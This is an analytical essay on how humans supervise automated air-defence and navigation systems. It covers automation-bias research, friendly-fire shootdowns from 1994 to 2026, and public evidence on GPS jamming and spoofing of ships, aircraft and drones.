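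During the Second World War the RAF wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before his attention failed. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, devised a substitute task, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step each second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps. The pointer jumped 12 times in each half hour, and the volunteers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each of the next three.

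Rare signals are harder to notice even when people have not been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, gave people a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Supervisors of automated systems usually have other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 24 people without pilot training steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another. The first group noticed about a third of the system's failures, and the second noticed 82%. When monitoring the gauges was their only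 task, people caught nearly all the failures.

That result suggests that people miss failures as much because of how they divide their attention as because they are tired. Checking a machine that seems steady takes time from other work, so people check it less. This is usually reasonable, but it leaves them unprepared when the machine is wrong.

If Riggs's count of false tracks is right, the Patriot battalion that shot down the F-18 in 2003 had a far better record than the laboratory participants. Its crews also had much more practice at doubting what their screens showed. People may supervise a system that fails often more closely than one that fails once in a million encounters.

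### Following the machine

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and published the results as *Automation Bias* (1998). The automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction correctly, such as a change of altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although the instruments showed them. The simulator also produced a false warning of an engine fire, which the other engine instruments did not support. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

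The pilots' study had no comparison group working without automation. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included one, testing 80 students on a simpler flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. On events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

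In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made automation bias errors as often as people working alone. Explicit training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias affect novices and experts alike, that simple practice does not remove them, and that teams are vulnerable too. They attributed both largely to the way people allocate attention when several tasks compete for it.

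The size of the effect varies widely. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, reviewed studies of computer advice in medicine. In the trials they could combine, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is much smaller than the difference between Skitka's two groups of students, so no single laboratory percentage can serve as the rate at which missile crews approve wrong targets.

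### The slow return to control

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to understand the situation before acting. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. But the operator has had little recent practice and hasn't been making the decisions that would have kept the details of the process in mind.

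In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants chose routes with the help of a computer adviser, which then failed. People who had relied on fuller automation knew less about the situation and took longer to decide after the failure. These effects were smaller among people who had kept some part in the decisions.

Studies of automated cars give some idea of how long people need to take over from automation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The fastest took about two seconds and the slowest about 26. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control. These drivers had only to look at the road, whereas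 a Patriot crew has to work out whether a symbol on a screen is a missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute in all.

Pilots lose some skills faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. An air defence supervisor depends on the equivalents of those weaker skills, because the job consists of knowing what is in the sky and recognising when the display may be wrong.

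### Advice on whom to shoot

Few of these experiments involved a decision to fire. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) came closer. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it was. A robot or on-screen assistant agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated drone strike. When the assistant disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423). Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and the random advice lowered their accuracy to about 50%.

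People in the task had only a fading memory to weigh against the advice, which made deference likely. A battery crew can check its instruments again, but crews often have to decide from a brief, ambiguous picture, as the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* crews did.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents first identified aircraft by themselves, then received a recommendation. The survey attributed it to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as having more or less testing and training. A control group received no recommendation. Because each person answered before and after, the researchers could see whether the advice changed the answer.

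People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be. A short introduction to an automated system might therefore move a soldier from suspicion to overconfidence, but this is a guess, because the experiment compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone.

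### How well students stand in for crews

Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public partly because experts' earlier training might have biased the answers and made countries harder to compare. That suits a study of general attitudes, but it limits what the results show about how a missile crew will behave, because a crew's training sets it apart from the public.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. Mosier's professional pilots made the same kinds of errors as Skitka's students. Among radiologists, wrong advice misled the more experienced less often, but their accuracy still fell. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures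 were 82% and 46%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had all taken a course in using AI. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

Other differences between the laboratory and a battery could make real crews perform better or worse than students. Experimenters plant many failures in an hour or two, while a real system may go years without one, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would miss more failures when they are rare. But students lose nothing by being wrong, and they have not spent months learning how the equipment misbehaves. Unlike students, a real crew may have to decide whether the symbol on the screen is about to kill everyone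 in the room, and fear could make them check more carefully or fire sooner.

If a machine proposes wrong targets at a rate *m* and the supervisor rejects a share *c* of them, the rate of wrong shots is *m*(1 − *c*). A supervisor as trusting as Skitka's students, with *c* at about 35%, would allow about two-thirds of the wrong shots, while one who rejected 95% of the wrong targets would allow one in 20. But a more sceptical supervisor will also reject some real missiles. Experiments on automation bias seldom measure the harm from that error, which in air defence may kill more people than wrong shots do.

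### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe the Soviet warning system in September 1983 is the standard example of a person catching a machine's error. The system reported five missiles, but he had been told to expect a massive American attack. He also did not fully trust the satellites, and ground radars showed nothing. In David Hoffman's *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999), an interview for The Washington Post, Petrov recalled that he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

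Stanislav Petrov had several advantages that a Patriot crew does not. He had minutes to think and a second kind of sensor to wait for. He also had a reason to doubt the warning that didn't come from the machine, which was his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. He was an engineer, and he later told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. Someone else on duty that night might have passed the warning on as genuine, in which case the safeguard was Petrov himself and not something the organisation had built in.

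The story of Stanislav Petrov also leaves out much of the system around him. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued in *Did Stanislav Petrov Save the World in 1983? It's Complicated* (2022) that the alarm would have had to pass further checks before anyone ordered a launch. Petrov's judgement was right, but nobody can say how much harm it prevented. The case is famous because of its outcome, and the same reasoning would look like a fatal error if the missiles had been real.

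### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters' radar detected the helicopters, but people made every identification, and no computer classified the helicopters as hostile or proposed a shot.

*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reviews the Air Force's inquiry into the shootdown. *Friendly Fire* (2000), by Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, reconstructs the event. The helicopters were answering one IFF mode with the code for flights in Turkey, because nobody had made sure their pilots knew that Iraq had a different code. The lead fighter pilot also tried the encrypted mode and got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. The helicopters and fighters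 were also using incompatible radios, so their pilots could not talk to each other.

The lead pilot then flew past for a visual check. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that changed their outline, and he took them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-made type. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, but the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. An AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to control the area and had tracked the Black Hawks earlier in their flight, but its crew did not warn the fighters.

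About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots, much longer than a Patriot crew gets. The pilots could look for themselves and consult a colleague and a radar aircraft, but every check failed. As in the Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases, a missing reply counted as evidence of an enemy, and a second opinion that seemed independent only repeated the first. Snook blamed what he called practical drift, in which each unit slowly departs from the written rules as it adapts to its own daily work, until the units' practices no longer fit together.

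### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

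Many readers took "air defenses" to mean missile batteries. Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* described Kuwaiti operators mistaking the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture. A commentary in New Lines Magazine compared the losses with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and presented them as a warning about AI.

Within a day or two, reporters had a different account. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18, citing three people familiar with the initial reports. TWZ (The War Zone) could not confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF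 F-15E Strike Eagles*, but thought the damage visible on one jet was consistent with an air-to-air missile. Video that TWZ later examined in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in such an interception, the intercepting pilot should query the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly reply comes, fly close enough to look. He said that even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. He inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles were heat-seeking, had small warheads and came from behind. If so, the F/A-18 would have been fairly close, and the F-15E is hard to confuse with anything Iran flies.

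The published explanations are guesses. *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026), a Dutch report from Up in the Sky, named faulty communication with ground control or a defective IFF system as the most likely explanations. It also noted that investigators were examining whether ground-based systems played a part. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and that the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see", though he found even this barely plausible. If it is true, Laird's account of a misread radar picture and the press accounts of a fighter pilot could describe two parts of the same mistake.

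Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported that three men whom Iranian state television presented as F-5 pilots claimed in June to have bombed Camp Buehring, a US base in Kuwait. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the American F-15Es. In August, when a retired US general spoke publicly about the raid, TWZ (2026) found that the US government had still not confirmed it. The dates also fit only loosely, because the men said the raid took place on the second day of the war and the F-15Es were shot down early on the third. A raid the day before would not have put Iranian and American jets in the same airspace at the time of the shootdown, though it could have left Kuwaiti crews nervous, as could the Iranian drone that killed six US soldiers at the port of Shuaiba on 1 March.

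CENTCOM said in March that it was investigating, but no result has appeared. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in its 5 October update, still listed the three jets under friendly fire based on CENTCOM's March statement, without naming a shooter or a cause. On the present evidence, the case is a human misidentification, like the Black Hawk shootdown. That classification would change if investigators found that an automated ground system had labelled the jets hostile and passed the label to the pilot.

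### Different mistakes and the same mistake

Supporters of automation can cite the Black Hawk and Kuwait cases, in which people with time and good eyesight killed or nearly killed their own allies, and no machine has been shown to have misled them. They can also cite the CNAS figures on civilian casualties in Afghanistan and the fact that software does not get frightened.

Scharre points out that different people make different mistakes, while launchers running the same software make the same ones. Petrov's case shows that a person can also use knowledge that nobody wrote into the machine's criteria.

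The value of that diversity depends on what the people are looking at. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that a computer failed to announce. If two such supervisors' lapses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time, yet her two-person crews did no better than individuals. People who depend on the same screen can share its errors, and in 1994 the second F-15 pilot did not correct the first pilot's misidentification. One person can also repeat the same error, as a faulty machine would. If the Journal's sources are right, one pilot in Kuwait made the same misidentification three times in a row.

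Human supervisors help most when they have information the machine lacks and time to use it. The Patriot battery that held fire on the second F-18 in 2003 had time to examine the flight data. The crew that fired on the Tornado had neither time nor a link to headquarters, and a second soldier in the same van would have seen the same symbol.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together tended to improve results when the human was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. Someone who overrules a good machine will often be wrong. But average accuracy is a poor guide for air defence, because a supervisor who slightly lowers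 it may still be worth having if they stop one battery from firing on a whole formation. None of these experiments included a failure of that size.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

It would help to know whether people or machines shoot at friendly aircraft more often. The record can't supply the answer, even roughly.

There have been too few friendly-fire shootdowns to compare the error rates of automated defences and human pilots reliably. Two Patriot shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about one in 170,000 flights and one in 5,700. A comparison also needs such an estimate for human pilots. If automated defences and human pilots had met friendly aircraft equally often and were equally prone to error, all five known shootdowns would still come from the same side by chance one time in 16.

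Automated systems and people have not encountered friendly aircraft equally often or under similar conditions. Commanders assign the fastest threats to automated systems, because people react too slowly, and leave ambiguous cases to people. Either may therefore look worse in a comparison, since a machine has no time to check its targets again and a pilot is sent to inspect contacts that no one could identify. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each has examined and correctly left alone.

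Even the number of errors attributed to machines or to people depends on who sorts the incidents. The Tornado shootdown is a machine error if the mistake was the Patriot system's classification of the aircraft, and a human error if it was the crew's approval of the shot. The *Gettysburg* incident can also be assigned to either. Near misses, and wrong shots that an operator refused, are mostly left out of both counts.

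Researchers could compare crews and software more fairly by replaying the same recorded encounters to both, with real missiles and friendly aircraft mixed in realistic proportions. The result would hold for the recorded situations but might not hold for new ones, which an opponent would try to create.

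## Field observation: what jamming and spoofing do to working systems

An opponent who interferes with the radio signals a machine depends on can put it into a situation its designers never tested. The best public evidence comes from satellite navigation, because ships and airliners broadcast their positions and the companies that track them notice when those positions stop making sense. Armed forces publish almost nothing about interference with their radars or IFF. The navigation evidence applies to automated defences only indirectly, because a navigation receiver gives a vehicle its position and doesn't choose targets.

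### How a receiver finds its position

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the American satellite navigation system, and Europe, Russia and China run others. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance, at about 300 metres for every millionth of a second. Because the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, it has to find four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the clock error. It needs at least four satellites, and each gives one equation:

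measured range = true distance to the satellite + *c* × clock error

Here *c* is the speed of light. The solution gives the exact time as well as the position, and communication networks and power grids rely on that time.

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very weak when they reach the ground (Jafarnia Jahromi, 2013). Signal strength falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer than a satellite, so it needs only a millionth of the satellite's power to match its signal strength at the receiver.

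A jammer uses this advantage to bury the signal in noise, and a spoofer uses it to imitate the satellites. The format of the civilian signals is public, and ordinary civilian receivers have had no way to verify who sent a signal. Armed forces also have encrypted signals. An opponent without the key cannot generate these but can still jam them or rebroadcast genuine ones late.

### Why good spoofing gives no warning

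A jammed receiver loses its satellite signals and the crew gets an alarm, but a spoofed receiver still has a full set of signals and can display a position. Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, who studied the threat to civilian receivers, pointed out that a receiver that cannot detect spoofing cannot warn its users.

Receivers can compare the satellites with one another. With five or more in view, there are more equations than unknowns, so a faulty satellite gives a range that doesn't fit the rest. This test catches a broken satellite and some clumsy spoofing, but it fails if all the false signals fit the same false place and time.

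In the summer of 2013, a University of Texas team led by aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys demonstrated GPS spoofing on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 213-foot yacht in the Mediterranean. According to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), two graduate students on the upper deck broadcast false GPS signals that slowly overpowered the genuine ones, and no alarm sounded. When the navigation system showed the ship off course, the crew corrected for this, and each correction took the real ship further from its route. iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing* reports that the electronic chart showed a straight line while the wake showed a curve. Humphreys said they could all feel the ship turn.

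The crew responded correctly to the position they were given. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain why a ship's other instruments may not expose the deception. A ship has a compass and a speed log, so it can predict its position and compare the prediction with GPS. Engineers call the difference the innovation, and a large one is a warning. But ocean currents push ships away from their predicted positions, and nobody on board knows the current exactly. An unknown current of one knot moves a ship a nautical mile in an hour, and a false position drifting at the same rate produces the same innovation.

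Bhatti and Humphreys propose a detector that uses sensors modern ships already have to look for these differences. A stricter alarm threshold leaves the spoofer less room but causes false alarms when the current changes. Their demonstration shows that the attack works on a real ship with a real crew, but the team was on board the yacht, so it doesn't show how hard the attack would be from a distance. It also doesn't show how often anyone has tried it.

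Receivers can also check the direction signals come from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single false transmitter sends all of its signals from one direction. A briefing from a Pentagon research service, DSIAC (2020), lists this test along with signal authentication, checks for unusual signal power, and comparison with independent sources such as inertial sensors, wheel counters and cameras. The difficulty is partly commercial, and *Straight Talk on Anti-Spoofing*, by Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys, called such protection necessary but "a tough sell".

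A decoy deceives a radar in a similar way, but it is a physical object. The *Missouri*'s chaff deceived an American gun, and a small drone can carry reflectors that make it look like a larger aircraft. In June 1982 Israel flew drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa valley. The Syrians switched on their radars and fired at the drones, which revealed the batteries and used up missiles before the real attack. Israel's plan did not depend on the Syrians hitting their own aircraft.

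### From interference to failure

A vehicle that loses satellite navigation usually falls back on inertial navigation, which calculates movement since the last known position from measured acceleration, so small errors accumulate. Over a short flight, a constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is a thousandth of a metre per second squared, the position is wrong by about two metres after one minute and about 180 metres after ten. Inertial navigation therefore suits a missile with a short flight much better than a drone that stays up for hours.

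People also practise less with fallback methods than with the systems they normally use. In November 2026 Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a parliamentary hearing that some 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Soldiers still train with map and compass, but when asked whether fighting that way would be efficient and effective, Tedman answered, "No, is the simple answer."

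Wrong data can do more harm than missing data because the system keeps using it. A timing error of one microsecond in a signal shifts the measured range by 300 metres. Radars that share tracks need a common clock and must know their own positions exactly. If a false signal moved one radar's recorded position by a kilometre, every aircraft it reported to the others would be a kilometre out. A neighbouring battery might then see two tracks for one aircraft, with a friendly reply on only one of them. This is an inference from how shared tracking works, and no public record describes it happening in combat.

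An opponent can also attack the radar directly by sending it echoes from aircraft that do not exist. The false track that preceded the loss of the F-18 in 2003 had much the same effect, although it probably came from other American radars. Opponents can jam IFF too, which made simulated friendly fire far more common in the 1988 Green Flag exercise.

Some aircrews choose not to answer IFF interrogations. During the Vietnam War, US F-4 fighters carried equipment that triggered the transponders of North Vietnamese MiGs and used the replies to locate them. A pilot who knows an enemy can do this has good reason to keep his transponder silent over hostile territory, and he may come within range of a friendly battery on the way home before he has switched it back on.

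Interference also affects the crew's expectations. Militaries often jam during an attack, so a crew that suddenly loses its navigation or radio link may reasonably conclude that missiles are coming. It has also lost some of the information it needs to recognise a friend. Frequent interference can instead teach people to disregard warnings, as happened in airliners.

### Airliners and ships, 2023 to 2026

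In September 2023, crews flying over Iraq near the Iranian border began reporting false GPS positions. One business jet nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance, which would have been dangerous. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that the number of flights encountering spoofing rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to about 1,500 a day that August. OPSGROUP focused particularly on the ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. Given a false position, the system could issue a "pull up" warning while the aircraft was cruising miles above the ground. Pilots who have heard several false warnings may hesitate when one is real.

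Shipping in the Persian Gulf met interference on a larger scale after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reported that within a day ships' systems were showing them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Several firms counted the affected ships:

| Who counted | Period | Ships affected |
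|---|---|---|
| Windward | 28 February | More than 1,100 |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | 28 February to 3 March | 655, in 1,735 separate events |
| Starboard Maritime Intelligence | From 28 February | At least 1,000 |
| Windward | 7 March | More than 1,650 |
| Evidence to the UK Parliament | June | 970 a day |

The Starboard count comes from The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, and the second Windward count from The Indian Express's *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz*. Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence counted in four, so the two firms must define interference or the area differently. The events Lloyd's List recorded typically lasted three to four hours, so the average affected ship had roughly eight to eleven hours of interference over the four days. Windward's figures are consistent with each other, since 1,650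 ships was a 55% rise on the previous week.

The June figure needs more caution. Lee Willcox-Jones, an expert at the research organisation Satellite Applications Catapult, told the parliamentary hearing that interference had jammed 970 ships a day "in the Strait of Hormuz". Yet UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British naval office that advises merchant ships, implies only about 640 complete passages through the strait in the 30 days to early July, or 21 a day. UKMTO counts ships by their position broadcasts, so it misses ships that have switched these off and could miss some that are jammed. Those missing ships can hardly explain a gap of more than forty to one. The 970 ships were probably spread across the Gulf and its approaches, many of them at anchor.

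The National also reports that 98% of recorded jamming worldwide was happening in the Gulf, but does not say who recorded it. Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at Windward, told Hunt that interference was also "endemic" in places such as the Baltic and the Black Sea, so the 98% probably comes from a narrower count.

Nobody has established who transmitted the signals. The National describes Iran as the main instigator, while The Indian Express says that suspicion fell on Iran without official confirmation. Analysts quoted by The Insider thought the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be jamming, to throw off satellite-guided weapons. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Hunt that interference is a simple defence against drones. The uncertainty affects how to classify these cases, because a government that jams to protect its own ports and airfields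 will disrupt its friends' receivers along with the enemy's. Merchant crews suffer the same failure whoever sent the signal.

These numbers measure exposure to interference and are weak evidence about accidents. Windward's data showed traffic in the strait slowing, and some tankers turned back or stopped broadcasting their positions, which other ships use to avoid collisions. Linking a particular accident to interference is harder. On 17 June 2025, during an earlier period of jamming, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the strait. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, which interference could have contributed to.

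The counts also mostly capture crude spoofing. Trackers look for positions that jump, form circles or cross dry land, and a captain whose chart places him at an airport knows that it is wrong. A slow drift like the one on the *White Rose of Drachs* would look like an ordinary voyage to both the trackers and the crew. The published figures are therefore good evidence that obvious interference has become common, but they reveal almost nothing about how often subtle spoofing occurs.

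### The RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. How it got there is still disputed. Early Iranian reports said that Iranian forces had shot it down, but officials then credited an electronic attack. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper anonymously that specialists had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as though returning to its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two landing sites differed slightly in altitude.

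The NATO-led force in Afghanistan announced that operators had lost control of a drone over the west of the country. US officials blamed a malfunction and denied that Iran had brought it down.

In both accounts, the drone lost its control link and then flew without an operator. They differ on whether Iran cut the link and on what steered the drone afterwards. The drone's good condition fits a controlled landing, but might also fit a gentle uncontrolled descent. The main objection to the Iranian account is that a secret military aircraft would probably use encrypted GPS and inertial sensors, both of which would resist a simple false signal.

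Six months later, in June 2012, Humphreys and fellow researchers spoofed a commercially available drone in a demonstration for the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Megayacht News (2013). This made part of the story more plausible, but that drone used unencrypted GPS. The result would apply to the RQ-170 only if jamming its encrypted signal made it accept the civilian one, and nobody has published evidence that its designers allowed this. The Iranian claim is possible but unproven, and both governments had reasons to prefer their own version. The RQ-170's flight data could settle the matter, but Iran has the aircraft and Washington has not released its records.

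### Guided weapons and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives clearer evidence that interference can defeat weapons that had recently worked well. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a set of GPS coordinates. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in March 2024 that the shell had hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time after about six weeks, as Russian units adapted their jamming. That drop raises the average number of shells needed for each hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

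Patt did not give the number of shells behind the percentages, so they are rough. That May, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments that also put the rate below 10%. The shell can fall back on inertial sensors, but these must survive being fired from a gun and are less accurate than those in a large missile. Excalibur's software had not changed in those six weeks, so the drop shows how an opponent can make a measured failure rate out of date.

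Most small attack drones depend on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Jamming cuts the link, often in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Units have also lost drones to their own army's jammers. From 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units responded with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable to carry the signals, which radio jammers cannot block.

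Another response to jamming was to move part of the guidance onto the drone. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software follows it for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this onboard navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures don't come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would explain why both armies want it.

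The change affects human control as well as accuracy. A pilot who loses the link after marking a target can no longer call off the attack if the target turns out to be an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. Because of the opponent's jamming, no person is in or on the loop for the last part of the attack. An opponent can also try to deceive the software's image recognition.

### The Il-20 over the Syrian coast

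On the evening of 17 September 2018, Israeli F-16s attacked targets around Latakia, in western Syria. Syrian air defences fired back, and at about 22.03 a missile from a Soviet-designed S-200 battery hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane returning to its base nearby, killing all 15 people on board. This was friendly fire, because Syria and Russia were allies.

Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel. It said the Israeli pilots had used the larger plane as cover, putting it in the line of fire, and had given Russia only one minute's warning of the raid. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile struck, and that Syrian batteries had fired dozens of missiles in several directions over about 40 minutes without checking for Russian aircraft. President Vladimir Putin spoke at first of tragic chance events, but the defence ministry continued to hold Israel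 solely responsible.

Russia's own start time for the raid would have given the Israeli jets time to return before the missile hit, as Israel says they did. By Russia's account the raid began at 21.40, nearly 23 minutes before the hit. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers about 340 kilometres in that time, more than the distance from Latakia to Israel. Other reports put the first explosions at around 22.00, which would have left much less time to return. Russia also maintained that the jets stayed off the coast until 22.40. Each side presented its own evidence, and no independent investigator has compared the two sets of radar data.

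Even the Russian version involves no false signal. The S-200's missile homes on radar energy reflected from its target, and a four-engined Il-20 reflects much more of it than an F-16. If the Israeli pilots did shelter behind the Il-20, they exploited a real aircraft's echo, an enemy tactic of the kind Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Otherwise, the raid contributed only by alarming the Syrian crews, who kept shooting after the threat had left.

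In both versions, the batteries could not reliably tell a Russian plane from an Israeli one. Within a week, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, promised Syria newer S-300 missiles whose IFF would keep them from targeting Russian aircraft. This suggests that he saw identification as a weakness, whatever the Israelis had done.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 of Azerbaijan Airlines left Baku for Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, with 67 people on board. About 40 minutes into the flight the crew reported losing GPS. Ukrainian drones had attacked Grozny several times that month, and Russian forces had been jamming satellite navigation in the region to stop them. Fog covered Grozny's airport.

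Something hit the aircraft twice in quick succession at 05:13 UTC as it was about to land, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). The pilots thought they had struck birds. Their hydraulic controls failed, and they crossed the Caspian Sea to Aktau, Kazakhstan, where the plane crashed short of the airport, killing 38 people.

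President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan said four days later that fire from the ground had damaged the plane near Grozny. Kazakhstan led the investigation because the crash happened there, and it reported in February 2025 that foreign metal objects had struck the plane. Russia's aviation agency objected that the report drew no conclusions about the cause and that Russia had not been allowed to examine the objects, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025) reports that an Azerbaijani government source told Reuters that Baku had a fragment of a missile from a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air defence system.

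Putin had apologised within days for a "tragic incident" without accepting responsibility. In October 2025 he said that a Russian air defence missile had exploded near the aircraft. In April 2026 the two foreign ministries announced a settlement and described the cause as an unintentional air defence strike.

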